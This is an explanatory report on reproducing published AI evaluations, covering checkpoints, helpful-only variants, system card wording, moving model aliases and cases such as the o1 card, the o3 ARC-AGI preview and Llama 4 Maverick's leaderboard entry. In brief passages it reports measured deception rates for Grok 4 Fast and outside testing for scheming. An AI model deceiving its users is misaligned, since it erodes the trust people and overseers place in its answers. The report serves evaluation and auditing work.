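# Access to the exact AI model versions that developers evaluated

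## Model versions and why a rerun needs the same one

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Together with the code that runs them, the weights determine how the model behaves. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models, test them and publish the scores around the time a model goes on sale. Some tests cover everyday skills like programming, and others cover dangerous ones, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. In an outside rerun, someone other than the developer tries to repeat one of these published tests. That person needs the questions, the grading method and the model itself. Getting the right model can be difficult because a single product name can cover several sets of weights over its life, and a developer makes many more that never go on sale.

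### From pretraining to release

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. During this process, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two related models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes training in the same way but uses the word "snapshot" for a checkpoint. For customers, "snapshot" usually means a fixed version that the developer does not intend to change and often sells under a dated name.

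Anthropic also trains a helpful-only version alongside the one it means to sell. This version follows instructions but lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers want it because refusals hide what the model can do. In one published result, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 was tested on running online influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to have become too easy to be informative. An outsider with access only to the released model cannot repeat that measurement.

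Developers also test the near-final checkpoints and then the release candidates, one of which becomes the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the company evaluates several checkpoints and bases its final judgment on both the release candidates and trends during training. A trend is a finding about a series of versions, so no one could reproduce it with the released model alone.

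Developers also keep updating models after release, sometimes under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch, so one model name can have two official scores.

| Stage | What it is | Can an ordinary customer call it? |
|---|---|---|
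| Pretrained model | Weights before assistant training | Rarely |
| Intermediate checkpoint | Copy saved partway through training | No |
| Helpful-only version | Branch without refusal training | No, though some outside testers can |
| Near-final checkpoint | Late copy that differs from the product | No |
| Release candidate | Version up for release | Only if it becomes the release |
| Release | The product at launch | Yes, sometimes only after vetting |
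| Later update | New weights or safeguards, perhaps under the old name | Yes |
| Retired version | Former product | No |

"Calling" a model here means sending it requests through the developer's programming interface. The table describes closed models, which run only on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a downloaded version is fixed by definition and so supports reliable evaluation. For closed models, they think this holds "only in principle". The provider would have to let users specify an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and assure users that it will do both. They knew of no provider that did all of this.

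### The weights and the served model

Even a customer who reaches the right weights is using a served model, which consists of the weights plus a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text), filters, a numerical precision and various settings.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the public with extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos 5.1, with some of those safeguards relaxed, to vetted users. A biology test could easily give different scores on the two products, and that difference would not be evidence of any difference in the weights.

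Requests sent to one model can also get answers from another. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how classifiers screen requests to the earlier Claude Fable 5. When they flag a request, the service can refuse it or send it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notify the user of the switch. A rerun script that ignores these notices would average the two models' answers and report them under one name.

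With a closed product, an outsider cannot tell which behaviour comes from the language model and which from the product's other components. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. Developers can tell, and they often test the model without those components. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, to see how the model itself behaves, but its customers get the model with classifiers on top. An outsider's rerun can therefore use the same weights as OpenAI's tests but include classifiers that those tests left out.

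### What else has to match

Two runs use the same thing only if these parts match along with the weights:

- the system prompt;
- filters, and whatever happens to a request that a filter catches;
- tools such as web search or a code sandbox, and the harness, meaning the program that feeds tasks to the model and decides how much of its earlier work it can see;
- reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem before answering, and any cap on the length of its output;
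- numerical precision, since providers can save money by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation);
- sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word.

Some of these seemingly minor details can affect results more than the difference between two generations of model. The best measurements come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and it tested GPT-6 Astra on them with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other.

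In the first harness, the score was 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 62.7% at the maximum, and 35.2% with reasoning off. In the second harness, every effort level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Because the effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness, an outsider who doesn't know the original effort level cannot correct for it afterwards by subtracting a typical effect.

Precision and sampling are harder to see from outside. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all the settings. It also notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests.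 Matching every part on the list should therefore reproduce a score within the range that chance allows, but not to the decimal.

### Who relies on the published results

Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a "model card", and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses "model report" for both. Anthropic's system cards each cover one new model, while its periodic risk reports cover all its models and safeguards together.

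Developers use the results in these cards to decide how to safeguard their models. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework, so it strengthened its protections. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Based on that judgment, which it held with some uncertainty, it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. If the tests behind such a judgment were faulty, the safeguards might be wrong too.

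Regulators have a direct interest in checking developers' results because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that users, investors and insurers also need some way to check a developer's claims. A company choosing a model has to decide whether a published score is a good guide to how the model will perform in its own work. Researchers build on the scores and use them to compare models and plot trends. But NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

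### What the same version can reveal

A rerun can give a different score from the published one because of a different model version, a different set-up, chance, or a fault in the original result. Only a fault in the original result is relevant to the developer's claim. Using the same version and set-up removes the first two causes, and statistics can put a limit on how much of the difference is due to chance.

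*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an invented example in which a model scores 47.3% on average over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, or 5.2 points either way. If an outsider's independent rerun has an interval of the same width, the margin of error for the difference between the two scores is 5.2 times the square root of two, or about 7.4 points. If both tests used the same version, chance alone would produce a bigger gap only about one time in twenty, so a rerun score of 35% would need an explanation. The same score from a later version would not, because that version might simply be worse at the task.

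A later version's score can't be treated as an upper limit on an earlier version's, because newer versions aren't reliably stronger. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Safeguards don't always lower scores either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points to two chemical and biological tests on which OpenAI's o1 did better with its safety measures than without them.

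Developers make plain errors that a rerun might catch. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026 and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, on September 22, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. In a June 2026 correction to the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, that the runs behind the published scores did not yet include. Anyone who followed the description would have graded the answers differently from Anthropic. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. The developers corrected these small errors, but an outsider who finds a mismatch on some other version cannot tell whether an error or a real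 difference between the models caused it.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes developers who report results only for models with safeguards on, and companies that tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. An outsider with access to the tested version can repeat a run many times to see whether the published score was typical or lucky, and can try the conditions that the developer left out. Access won't help an outsider find a test that the developer ran and never mentioned, and Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

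A low score can also reflect weak elicitation, where testers fail to get a model to show what it can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI staff changed those two settings and kept the same model, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that its official scores use one standard set-up without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable and address different questions, but the experiment is informative either way because the model stayed the same. If the 38.3% had come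 from a newer model, readers would probably have attributed the gain to a better model.

Reruns on another version can still be useful. They can expose a wrong answer key, whichever model takes the test. A buyer may also care more about today's product than about the one in the card, especially since Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. But checking what the developer claimed requires the version that the claim was about.

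### The order of the search

Anyone rerunning an evaluation first needs to know which version the developer tested. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer would state in a sentence or two which versions it tested and whether any was identical to the one it released. Without that statement, someone could easily rerun the evaluation on the wrong version. For example, the preview scores for OpenAI's o3 came from a different version than the one customers later received.

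Next, the outsider has to find out whether the developer still serves that version. If it does, the outsider should pin it, which means requesting the fixed snapshot by its full name instead of an alias. The provider can point an alias to a different snapshot at any time. The outsider then has to check, as far as the outputs allow, that the answers come from the pinned snapshot, and finish the work before the developer withdraws it.

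If the developer doesn't serve the version it evaluated, an outsider can ask for access. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would have developers publish replication data or explain what other access they offer, but a request still depends on the developer's goodwill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication, because OpenAI did not explicitly commit to having any evaluation replicated unless its leadership asked for a deeper assessment. A regulator, unlike a researcher, may be able to compel access.

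A developer can prepare for a rerun in advance by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that holds the weights, so that it can later prove which version it tested. Or it can place the weights in escrow with a third party that releases them or allows an examination only on agreed conditions. A hash can be used to confirm that a file is the right one, but the file can't be recovered from it, so a rerun years later also requires someone to have kept the weights and the code that runs them.

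## Finding out which version the developer tested

The system card is the first place to look for the tested version, and often the only public source. Cards rarely give this information in one place. The introduction may give one version for every test in the document, with exceptions listed a few pages later.

### The general rule and the words that qualify it

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, gives the simplest rule. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), every evaluation comes from "a near-final release checkpoint". Read literally, none of the scores belong to the model that customers got. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has the opposite rule: results come from the final deployed checkpoint "unless otherwise stated". For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic likewise reports on the final snapshots unless it specifies something else.

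Because of the word "unless", the reader has to check the rest of the card for exceptions. Searching for a few terms will find most of them.

| Wording in the card | What it implies about the weights |
|---|---|
| Final snapshot, final deployed checkpoint | Same as the product at launch |
| Release candidate | Same as the product only if the developer released that candidate unchanged |
| Near-final checkpoint | Different from the product, by an unstated amount |
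| Early snapshot, early version | Different, probably by more |
| Earlier but representative | Different, though the developer thinks the difference doesn't matter |
| Helpful-only | Different, with the refusal training left out or removed |
| Pre-mitigation, safeguards removed | Unclear: perhaps different weights, perhaps the same weights without filters |
| Iteration, variant | Unclear without more detail |

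Even "final" describes the model only as of the card's date. It doesn't cover updates after release or give the name a customer would use to request that model.

### Chapters where the version changes

Results from versions other than the released one appear mostly in the chapters on dangerous capabilities, for practical reasons. Studies with human participants take time, so they often start before training has finished. Testers often use a helpful-only version to avoid refusals. Outside testers need access before the launch, when the final version may not exist yet.

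Finding out which version the developer tested can take a lot of reading, as in the chemical and biological chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card. In the summary before the chapter, Anthropic writes that all the evaluations "in this section" ran on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says it ran them on several snapshots, including an earlier helpful-only one. Refusals had interfered with red teaming (attempts by experts to draw harmful help out of the model), trials with human participants and the automated tests for known biological weapons, so "several scores" on those tasks come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The automated tests for novel weapons used the final version.

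The second passage is more specific and is presumably the right one. It still doesn't establish where each score came from, because it refers to "several" rather than "all", and Anthropic presents the scores as those of Mythos 5.1. On two long virology tasks these were 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. The first score is only 0.01 above that level, so if it came from the helpful-only snapshot, someone with vetted access to Mythos 5.1 could run the same task, meet a few refusals, and get a score below 0.80 without anyone having made a mistake. The ambiguity matters little in this case, since Anthropic already applies the safeguards that go with crossing the lower of its two biological thresholds. It would be serious for a model near a threshold that would trigger new safeguards.

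Participants in the human studies "generally" used the earlier snapshot. Anthropic calls that snapshot representative, which may well be true. A developer could support such a claim with little effort by running both snapshots on one automated test that doesn't provoke refusals and publishing both scores. A close match wouldn't prove that the snapshots behave alike everywhere, but it would give readers some evidence for the claim.

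Outside testers often get another version. Anthropic gives them iterations of a model that have had harmlessness training, iterations that haven't, or both. xAI gave an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 to outside testers, who probed its refusals and looked for deception and scheming. The model card describes this work but gives no scores from it. A separate report by one of those testers may therefore cover a different version from the one in xAI's results tables.

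Comparison columns are an even weaker source. Anthropic generally takes figures for other companies' models from those companies or from public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself. At best, a rival model's score in such a table can help a reader find where the tested version might be recorded.

The test can also change between cards. Anthropic recently updated its implementation of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work that includes images. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old implementation, but they score 0.55 and 0.59 under the new one, which reverses their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. But a reader who compared Mythos 5.1's new score of 0.58 with Opus 5's old score of 0.59 would think the newer model slightly worse, and might look for a version difference to explain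 it.

### What "without safeguards" leaves open

Refusal training changes a model's weights, while filters and system prompts leave them unchanged. When a developer reports that it removed the safeguards for a test, an outsider needs to know which kind it removed.

xAI removed safeguards from Grok 4 Fast to test its dual-use capabilities (those useful for both good and harm), and most likely removed only the ones outside the model. xAI lists safety training, a system prompt and input filters as its protections, and it ran every evaluation on a near-final checkpoint. If that means a single checkpoint, xAI must have removed the prompt and filters and left the training in place.

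It is harder to tell which version of Grok 4.20 produced its dual-use scores. xAI labels the scores "pre-mitigation", which it explains as before safeguards are implemented, and it gives refusal training as an example of a safeguard. That could mean the scores come from weights that existed before refusal training, or from the final checkpoint with its input filter switched off. An outsider with access to the final checkpoint has the weights xAI tested only if the second reading is correct.

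A system prompt can matter as much as the weights. xAI reports that telling Grok 4 Fast to be honest reduces deception, and that it does this in practice. Later on the same page, it states that the deployed system prompt contains no explicit instruction against deception. The measured dishonesty rate was 0.47 with reasoning on, and 0.21 once xAI added such an instruction. Someone who reruns the test and gets 0.21 instead of 0.47 could therefore have the right weights but a different prompt. xAI publishes the system prompts of its consumer products, which helps with testing those products, but its API adds a fixed prefix of its own.

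The same card contains a sentence, probably left over from another document, about how xAI trained "Grok 4 Code", a different model. The slip is harmless in itself, but it is a reason to confirm details with the developer before paying for a rerun.

### The dispute over the o1 card

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on December 5, 2024. On several tests in its system card, o1 scored below o1-preview, the version OpenAI had been offering since September. The analyst Dylan Patel concluded that the new model was worse in many ways, and suspected that OpenAI had quantised it too heavily or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmark results came from an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the release version.

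*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a blog post by Mowshowitz, reproduces this exchange. Mowshowitz had drafted a review of the card assuming it described the released model, and had to rewrite the review. In the two days before publication, OpenAI gave no substantive answer to a request to clarify which parts of the card concerned the released o1.

OpenAI later revised the card to name two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". According to the revised card, the standard safety tests used the December 5 release, while outside red teaming and the tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, used the near-final checkpoint. Mowshowitz's review was therefore partly wrong. It attributes the standard refusal tests to the older checkpoint, and it guesses that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had tested the final o1, although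 the card listed METR's work under outside red teaming. These guesses were reasonable, since the original card didn't specify which checkpoint each test used.

OpenAI had two arguments for relying on the earlier results. Roon argued that the preparedness tests are "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what a model can do. In the revised card, OpenAI added that the later changes were incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, on the same base model, so the earlier frontier testing still applied.

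Roon's argument is the weaker of the two. As Mowshowitz points out, a developer needs an upper bound on a model's capabilities to certify that it is safe. Testing a less capable checkpoint gives a lower estimate. OpenAI itself described the preparedness results as a lower bound on potential risks.

The argument from incremental changes is better, but it depends on what the tests measured. A small improvement in instruction following may not affect a model's score on a virology quiz, but it could raise the score a lot on a test that requires using tools. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for reasons such as the model misusing its tools. A checkpoint that is better at following formats might avoid many of those failures. So two checkpoints that share a base model and differ by a modest amount of training won't necessarily score similarly on agent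 tasks.

This doesn't show that o1 was dangerous. OpenAI had rated it medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. Each rating covers a broad range, so the better checkpoint may have deserved the same ones. OpenAI could have settled this by repeating a few of the agent tests on the release version and publishing the results next to the old ones.

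Even with the revised card, an outsider could not have repeated the evaluations, because OpenAI never sold access to the near-final checkpoint. The version available through OpenAI's API was dated December 17, and the revised card explicitly excluded that version.

### The o3 preview and the o3 that customers got

Two weeks after releasing o1, OpenAI announced its successor, o3. ARC Prize had tested o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results for two settings, which it used at OpenAI's direction. With 6 samples per puzzle, the system scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles and used 33.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it scored 87.5%, using 5.7 billion tokens and about 172 times as much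 computing power.

OpenAI released o3 to customers on April 16, 2025, and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize ran the puzzles again on the released o3, which scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025).

The preview's 75.7% and the released model's 41% are both labeled "low," but the label refers to different conditions, so pairing them in a chart is misleading. For the preview, "low" meant low compute, with 6 samples per puzzle, while for the released model it is a reasoning setting that customers can select.

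There is no usable score at high effort. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got about 30 of them (82%) right. Its full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on the other 63. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the model had returned too few answers. Those answers were also probably not a fair sample, since the model tended to return the easier puzzles first.

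That leaves medium effort as the best available comparison, 22.7 points below the preview's cheaper run. Missing answers explain at most part of the gap. The model answered 93 of the 100 puzzles at medium effort, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still almost 16 points below the preview's. Chance is not a good explanation either. If the runs are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference between two scores from 100 puzzles each is about 13 points.

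ARC Prize lists five differences between the preview and released versions of o3. The first is that OpenAI confirmed the released version was a different model, but this doesn't explain how it differed. The second is that the preview handled only text, while the released version also accepted images. Nobody has published a measurement of how this affected the puzzle scores.

The third difference is compute. OpenAI indicated that customers could not get the amount the preview had used. The preview scored 11.8 points higher with 172 times as much compute. If that rate held at lower levels of compute, a loss of 22.7 points would require about 20,000 times less. The released model gained 12 points when moved from low to medium effort, while its cost per puzzle roughly doubled on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor test. At that rate, about four times less compute would be enough to lose 22.7 points.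 Neither calculation is very reliable, since drawing more samples is not the same as reasoning for longer, and costs on one test may not carry over to the other. Based on the public numbers, compute could explain nearly all of the gap or only a small part of it.

The fourth is training data. In December, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. The April account gives the figure as 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 "dataset", which could be read as including the evaluation puzzles. The December wording is narrower and probably more exact. The training set is meant for practice, and using it doesn't mean that OpenAI had the semi-private answers. It may still have helped a good deal with the format and the typical rules. ARC Prize noted in December that it had not yet tested a version without this training, so the size of the effect is unknown.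 The released o3 had no direct training on the puzzles, though it had probably been exposed to some of them, since they are public.

Finally, OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and other product uses. That could have cost it some skill at puzzles, or none.

All of these changed between the two measurements, so the gap can't be divided among them. Separating their effects would require intermediate versions: the preview without the puzzle training, the preview limited to the released model's compute, and the released model before its product tuning. Outsiders had access to none of these. They also couldn't run the released model with the preview's level of compute, because that wasn't for sale. Even a full set of versions might not give a neat breakdown, because training on the puzzles could help more when the model also has a large compute budget.

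So the two sets of scores don't show that OpenAI weakened the model before selling it, or that the December result was false. ARC Prize handled the episode well. It disclosed the training and the compute from the start, published the attempts and prompts from the high-compute run, and put a notice on the December article when the released model turned out to be different. Readers can still inspect the preview's answers, but nobody outside OpenAI can ask it a new question.

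### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

Even when a developer releases a model's weights, it may have tested a different version. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. The score, which ranked second, came from a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters and had not released. Meta described this version as an experimental chat version and entered it under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

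LMArena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the matchups for people to read. It then added Meta's released version, which entered the leaderboard at around 32nd place. Meta had disclosed the difference, but in wording that most readers of the headline score would not have noticed. Anyone who downloaded Maverick to check the claim had a copy that would never change, but it was not the version LMArena had originally ranked.

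### How the cards compare

These three cases date from 2024 and 2025, and the models in them are long out of date. The table compares the o1 card with later ones and describes access at launch, because developers withdraw models over time.

| Card | Developer | What the developer tested | How it identifies the version | Could an outsider call it at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI | Near-final checkpoint for preparedness tests and outside red teaming; December 5 release for standard safety tests | Two named checkpoints, after a revision | Near-final: no. December 5 release: in ChatGPT only |
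| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | xAI | Near-final checkpoint | By stage only | No, only its successor |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic | Several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only ones, and the release candidate | By type | Only the candidate that became the product |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | xAI | Final checkpoint unless stated; pre-mitigation for dual-use tests; early snapshot for outside testers | By stage only | Final: yes, in xAI's apps. Early snapshot: no |
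| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic | Final snapshots unless specified; earlier helpful-only snapshot for some biology tests | By type and product name | Fable: yes. Mythos: after vetting. Helpful-only: no |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | For the main safety benchmarks, the model without system-level safeguards | By product name | Only with classifiers on top |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic | For agent tests, the model without its extra production safeguards; a helpful-only variant for influence campaigns | By type and product name | Only the product, with safeguards |

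Anthropic released its newest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. The two products again share one underlying model. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the introductory section of their card does not differ meaningfully from earlier ones, so the rule about final snapshots presumably still applies. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users, and organisations can apply for Mythos through separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. This is an improvement for anyone rerunning cyber tests, because when Mythos 5.1 launched, the life sciences programme was open but the cybersecurity one was still to come.

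Current cards, such as those for Grok 4.20 and Mythos 5.1, improve on the original o1 card by stating at the start that most scores belong to the final model. Readers can then look for exceptions. Anthropic also explains why it used a different version for some tests, so readers can predict that a rerun on the product might produce more refusals and perhaps lower scores.

In the revised o1 card, OpenAI labels its two checkpoints and assigns groups of tests to each. The two Grok cards contain no checkpoint identifier, and the biology chapter for Mythos 5.1 refers only to an "earlier" helpful-only snapshot, without a label or date. A label lets two outside testers find out whether they had the same checkpoint and lets a researcher ask for a specific one, although it doesn't let anyone query a private checkpoint. Without labels, "the early snapshot" in one report and "an earlier version" in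 another could be the same model or models trained weeks apart.

Developers also commonly omit a plain statement, for each test, of whether the tested version is the same as the released one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for roughly this. An adequate statement, with invented names, might read: "Scores in chapter 8 come from checkpoint F, which customers can request as model-2026-09-01. The virology scores come from helpful-only checkpoint H, saved on August 3 and not available to customers." Writing this takes almost no work, since the developer's staff had to choose a checkpoint to run the test. It also reveals little about how the developer trained the model.

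The date of the card also matters, because developers revise their cards. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, after a better detection method caught answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. For the single-agent score, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This involved no new output, so the tested version stayed the same. For the multi-agent score, Anthropic removed the leaks and reran 11 problems. Eight were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A rerun like this makes it less clear which version was tested, since the new answers could in principle come from a later snapshot than the old ones.

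### Questions to put to a developer

A developer can answer most of these questions in one line. Asking about one named score at a time helps, because developers tend to answer a general question with a general rule.

1. Which checkpoint produced this score, and what do you call it internally?
2. On what date did you save that checkpoint, and on what date did you run the test?
3. Are its weights identical to those of the product at launch? If not, what training came in between?
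4. If you removed safeguards, did you change the weights or only switch off filters and prompts?
5. What system prompt, tools, reasoning effort and number of samples did you use?
6. Did outside testers use the same checkpoint? If not, which one did each of them have?
7. If you are applying results from an earlier checkpoint to the released model, which tests did you run on both, and what were the scores?
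8. Under what exact name can a customer request the tested version today, and until when?
9. Have you changed or rerun this result since you first published it, and on which version?

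## Model names that change what they point to

If an outsider knows which version the developer tested, and the provider still serves it, they can put its name in a script and send the test questions. The answers will come from the tested snapshot only if the provider still uses that name for it.

### From a name to an answer

Providers don't publish their serving systems in detail, but a request goes through roughly these steps:

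1. The customer's script sends the questions, the settings and a model name, such as gemini-flash-latest.
2. The provider looks up the name in a table that links names to snapshots.
3. A router sends the request to machines that have the snapshot's weights loaded.
4. The provider adds any system prompt of its own, runs its input filters, and converts text and images into numbers for the model.
5. The machines compute the answer at a certain numerical precision, and sampling code picks each word.
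6. Output filters check the answer, and the provider returns it, often with a field that names the version.

The simplest way to change what a model name points to is to edit the table in step 2. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that mirrors Google's changelog, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026 and pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to it. A script that used this alias would have reached a different model on May 20 than on May 18.

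Changes in the later steps can alter a model's answers while the name and the snapshot stay the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* has several examples from 2026. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged. In March, it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a more serious image bug in both models and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested GPT-6 Sol on images during those three days may no longer be able to reproduce their scores under the same model name.

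A provider could also change a system prompt, a filter or the model's numerical precision without the customer's request looking any different. Some changes affect only certain requests. Since July 30, OpenAI has run any request tagged "priority" in its new Fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast as standard processing. OpenAI calls this change backward compatible, and it may not affect scores, but requests from old scripts that use the tag now run in a different mode.

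### The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic makes the clearest promise. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one snapshot for as long as the ID exists, and any new version gets a new ID. Before the 4.6 generation, the IDs included a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Anthropic also accepts the alias claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the newest dated snapshot of that model. From the 4.6 generation on, the IDs have no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these undated IDs can switch to newer snapshots.

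Anthropic's promise covers a model's weights and "configuration", but not the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The differences could be larger on topics that the classifiers screen, such as virology.

OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that behaviour can change between snapshots, and recommends that customers use pinned versions and run their own evaluations. Some OpenAI snapshots have a date in their name, such as gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, which exists alongside gpt-image-2. But the flagship models in OpenAI's *Models*, such as gpt-6-astra, have undated IDs, and the ID alone doesn't show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias. An outsider should look for a dated snapshot on the model's own page and, if there isn't one, ask OpenAI whether the short name is fixed.

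OpenAI openly changes which model the name chat-latest points to. The name points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI released or replaced the version behind it on May 5, May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. The changelog entries call chat-latest a "snapshot", so that word doesn't guarantee a fixed version.

In the OpenAI forum thread *Model comparison pages*, a user disputes the company's assurance that snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent, and alleges almost two years of "stealth changes" to versioned models. One user's complaint doesn't establish that OpenAI swapped any weights, and changes like the image fixes could give the same impression.

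Google divides Gemini names into four types. A stable name, such as gemini-3.5-flash, points to a specific model, and stable models "usually don't change". A preview name sometimes includes a date, and Google gives at least two weeks' notice before deprecating the model. A "latest" alias switches to each new release, which can be a stable, preview or experimental model, and Google gives two weeks' notice of the switch by email. Google doesn't promise that experimental models will be stable.

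| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names meant to stay fixed | Every model ID, with or without a date | Pinned snapshots, some with a date | Stable names, "usually" |
| Names that move | Short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | chat-latest, and potentially other aliases | "Latest" aliases |
| When an alias moves | Typically within a week of a new snapshot, under the 2025 rule | Regularly, for chat-latest | With each release, after two weeks' notice |
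| What has changed, or can change, under a fixed name | Router, safety classifiers, sampling logic | Image handling, serving speed | Not specified |

The 2025 rule for Anthropic's aliases comes from Anthropic's *Models overview*.

### The dated Gemini name that Google redirected

In spring 2025, Google offered a model under the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. On May 6 it released a newer version, 05-06, and users of its developer forum correctly reported that the old name was returning the new model. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), Google's announcement, states that the 03-25 version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)".

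One customer posted the evidence in the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. The customer had requested the 03-25 version, but the modelVersion field in the response listed the 05-06 version. The customer had spent hours looking for a fault in the code, assuming that Google would return an error if a model name was wrong.

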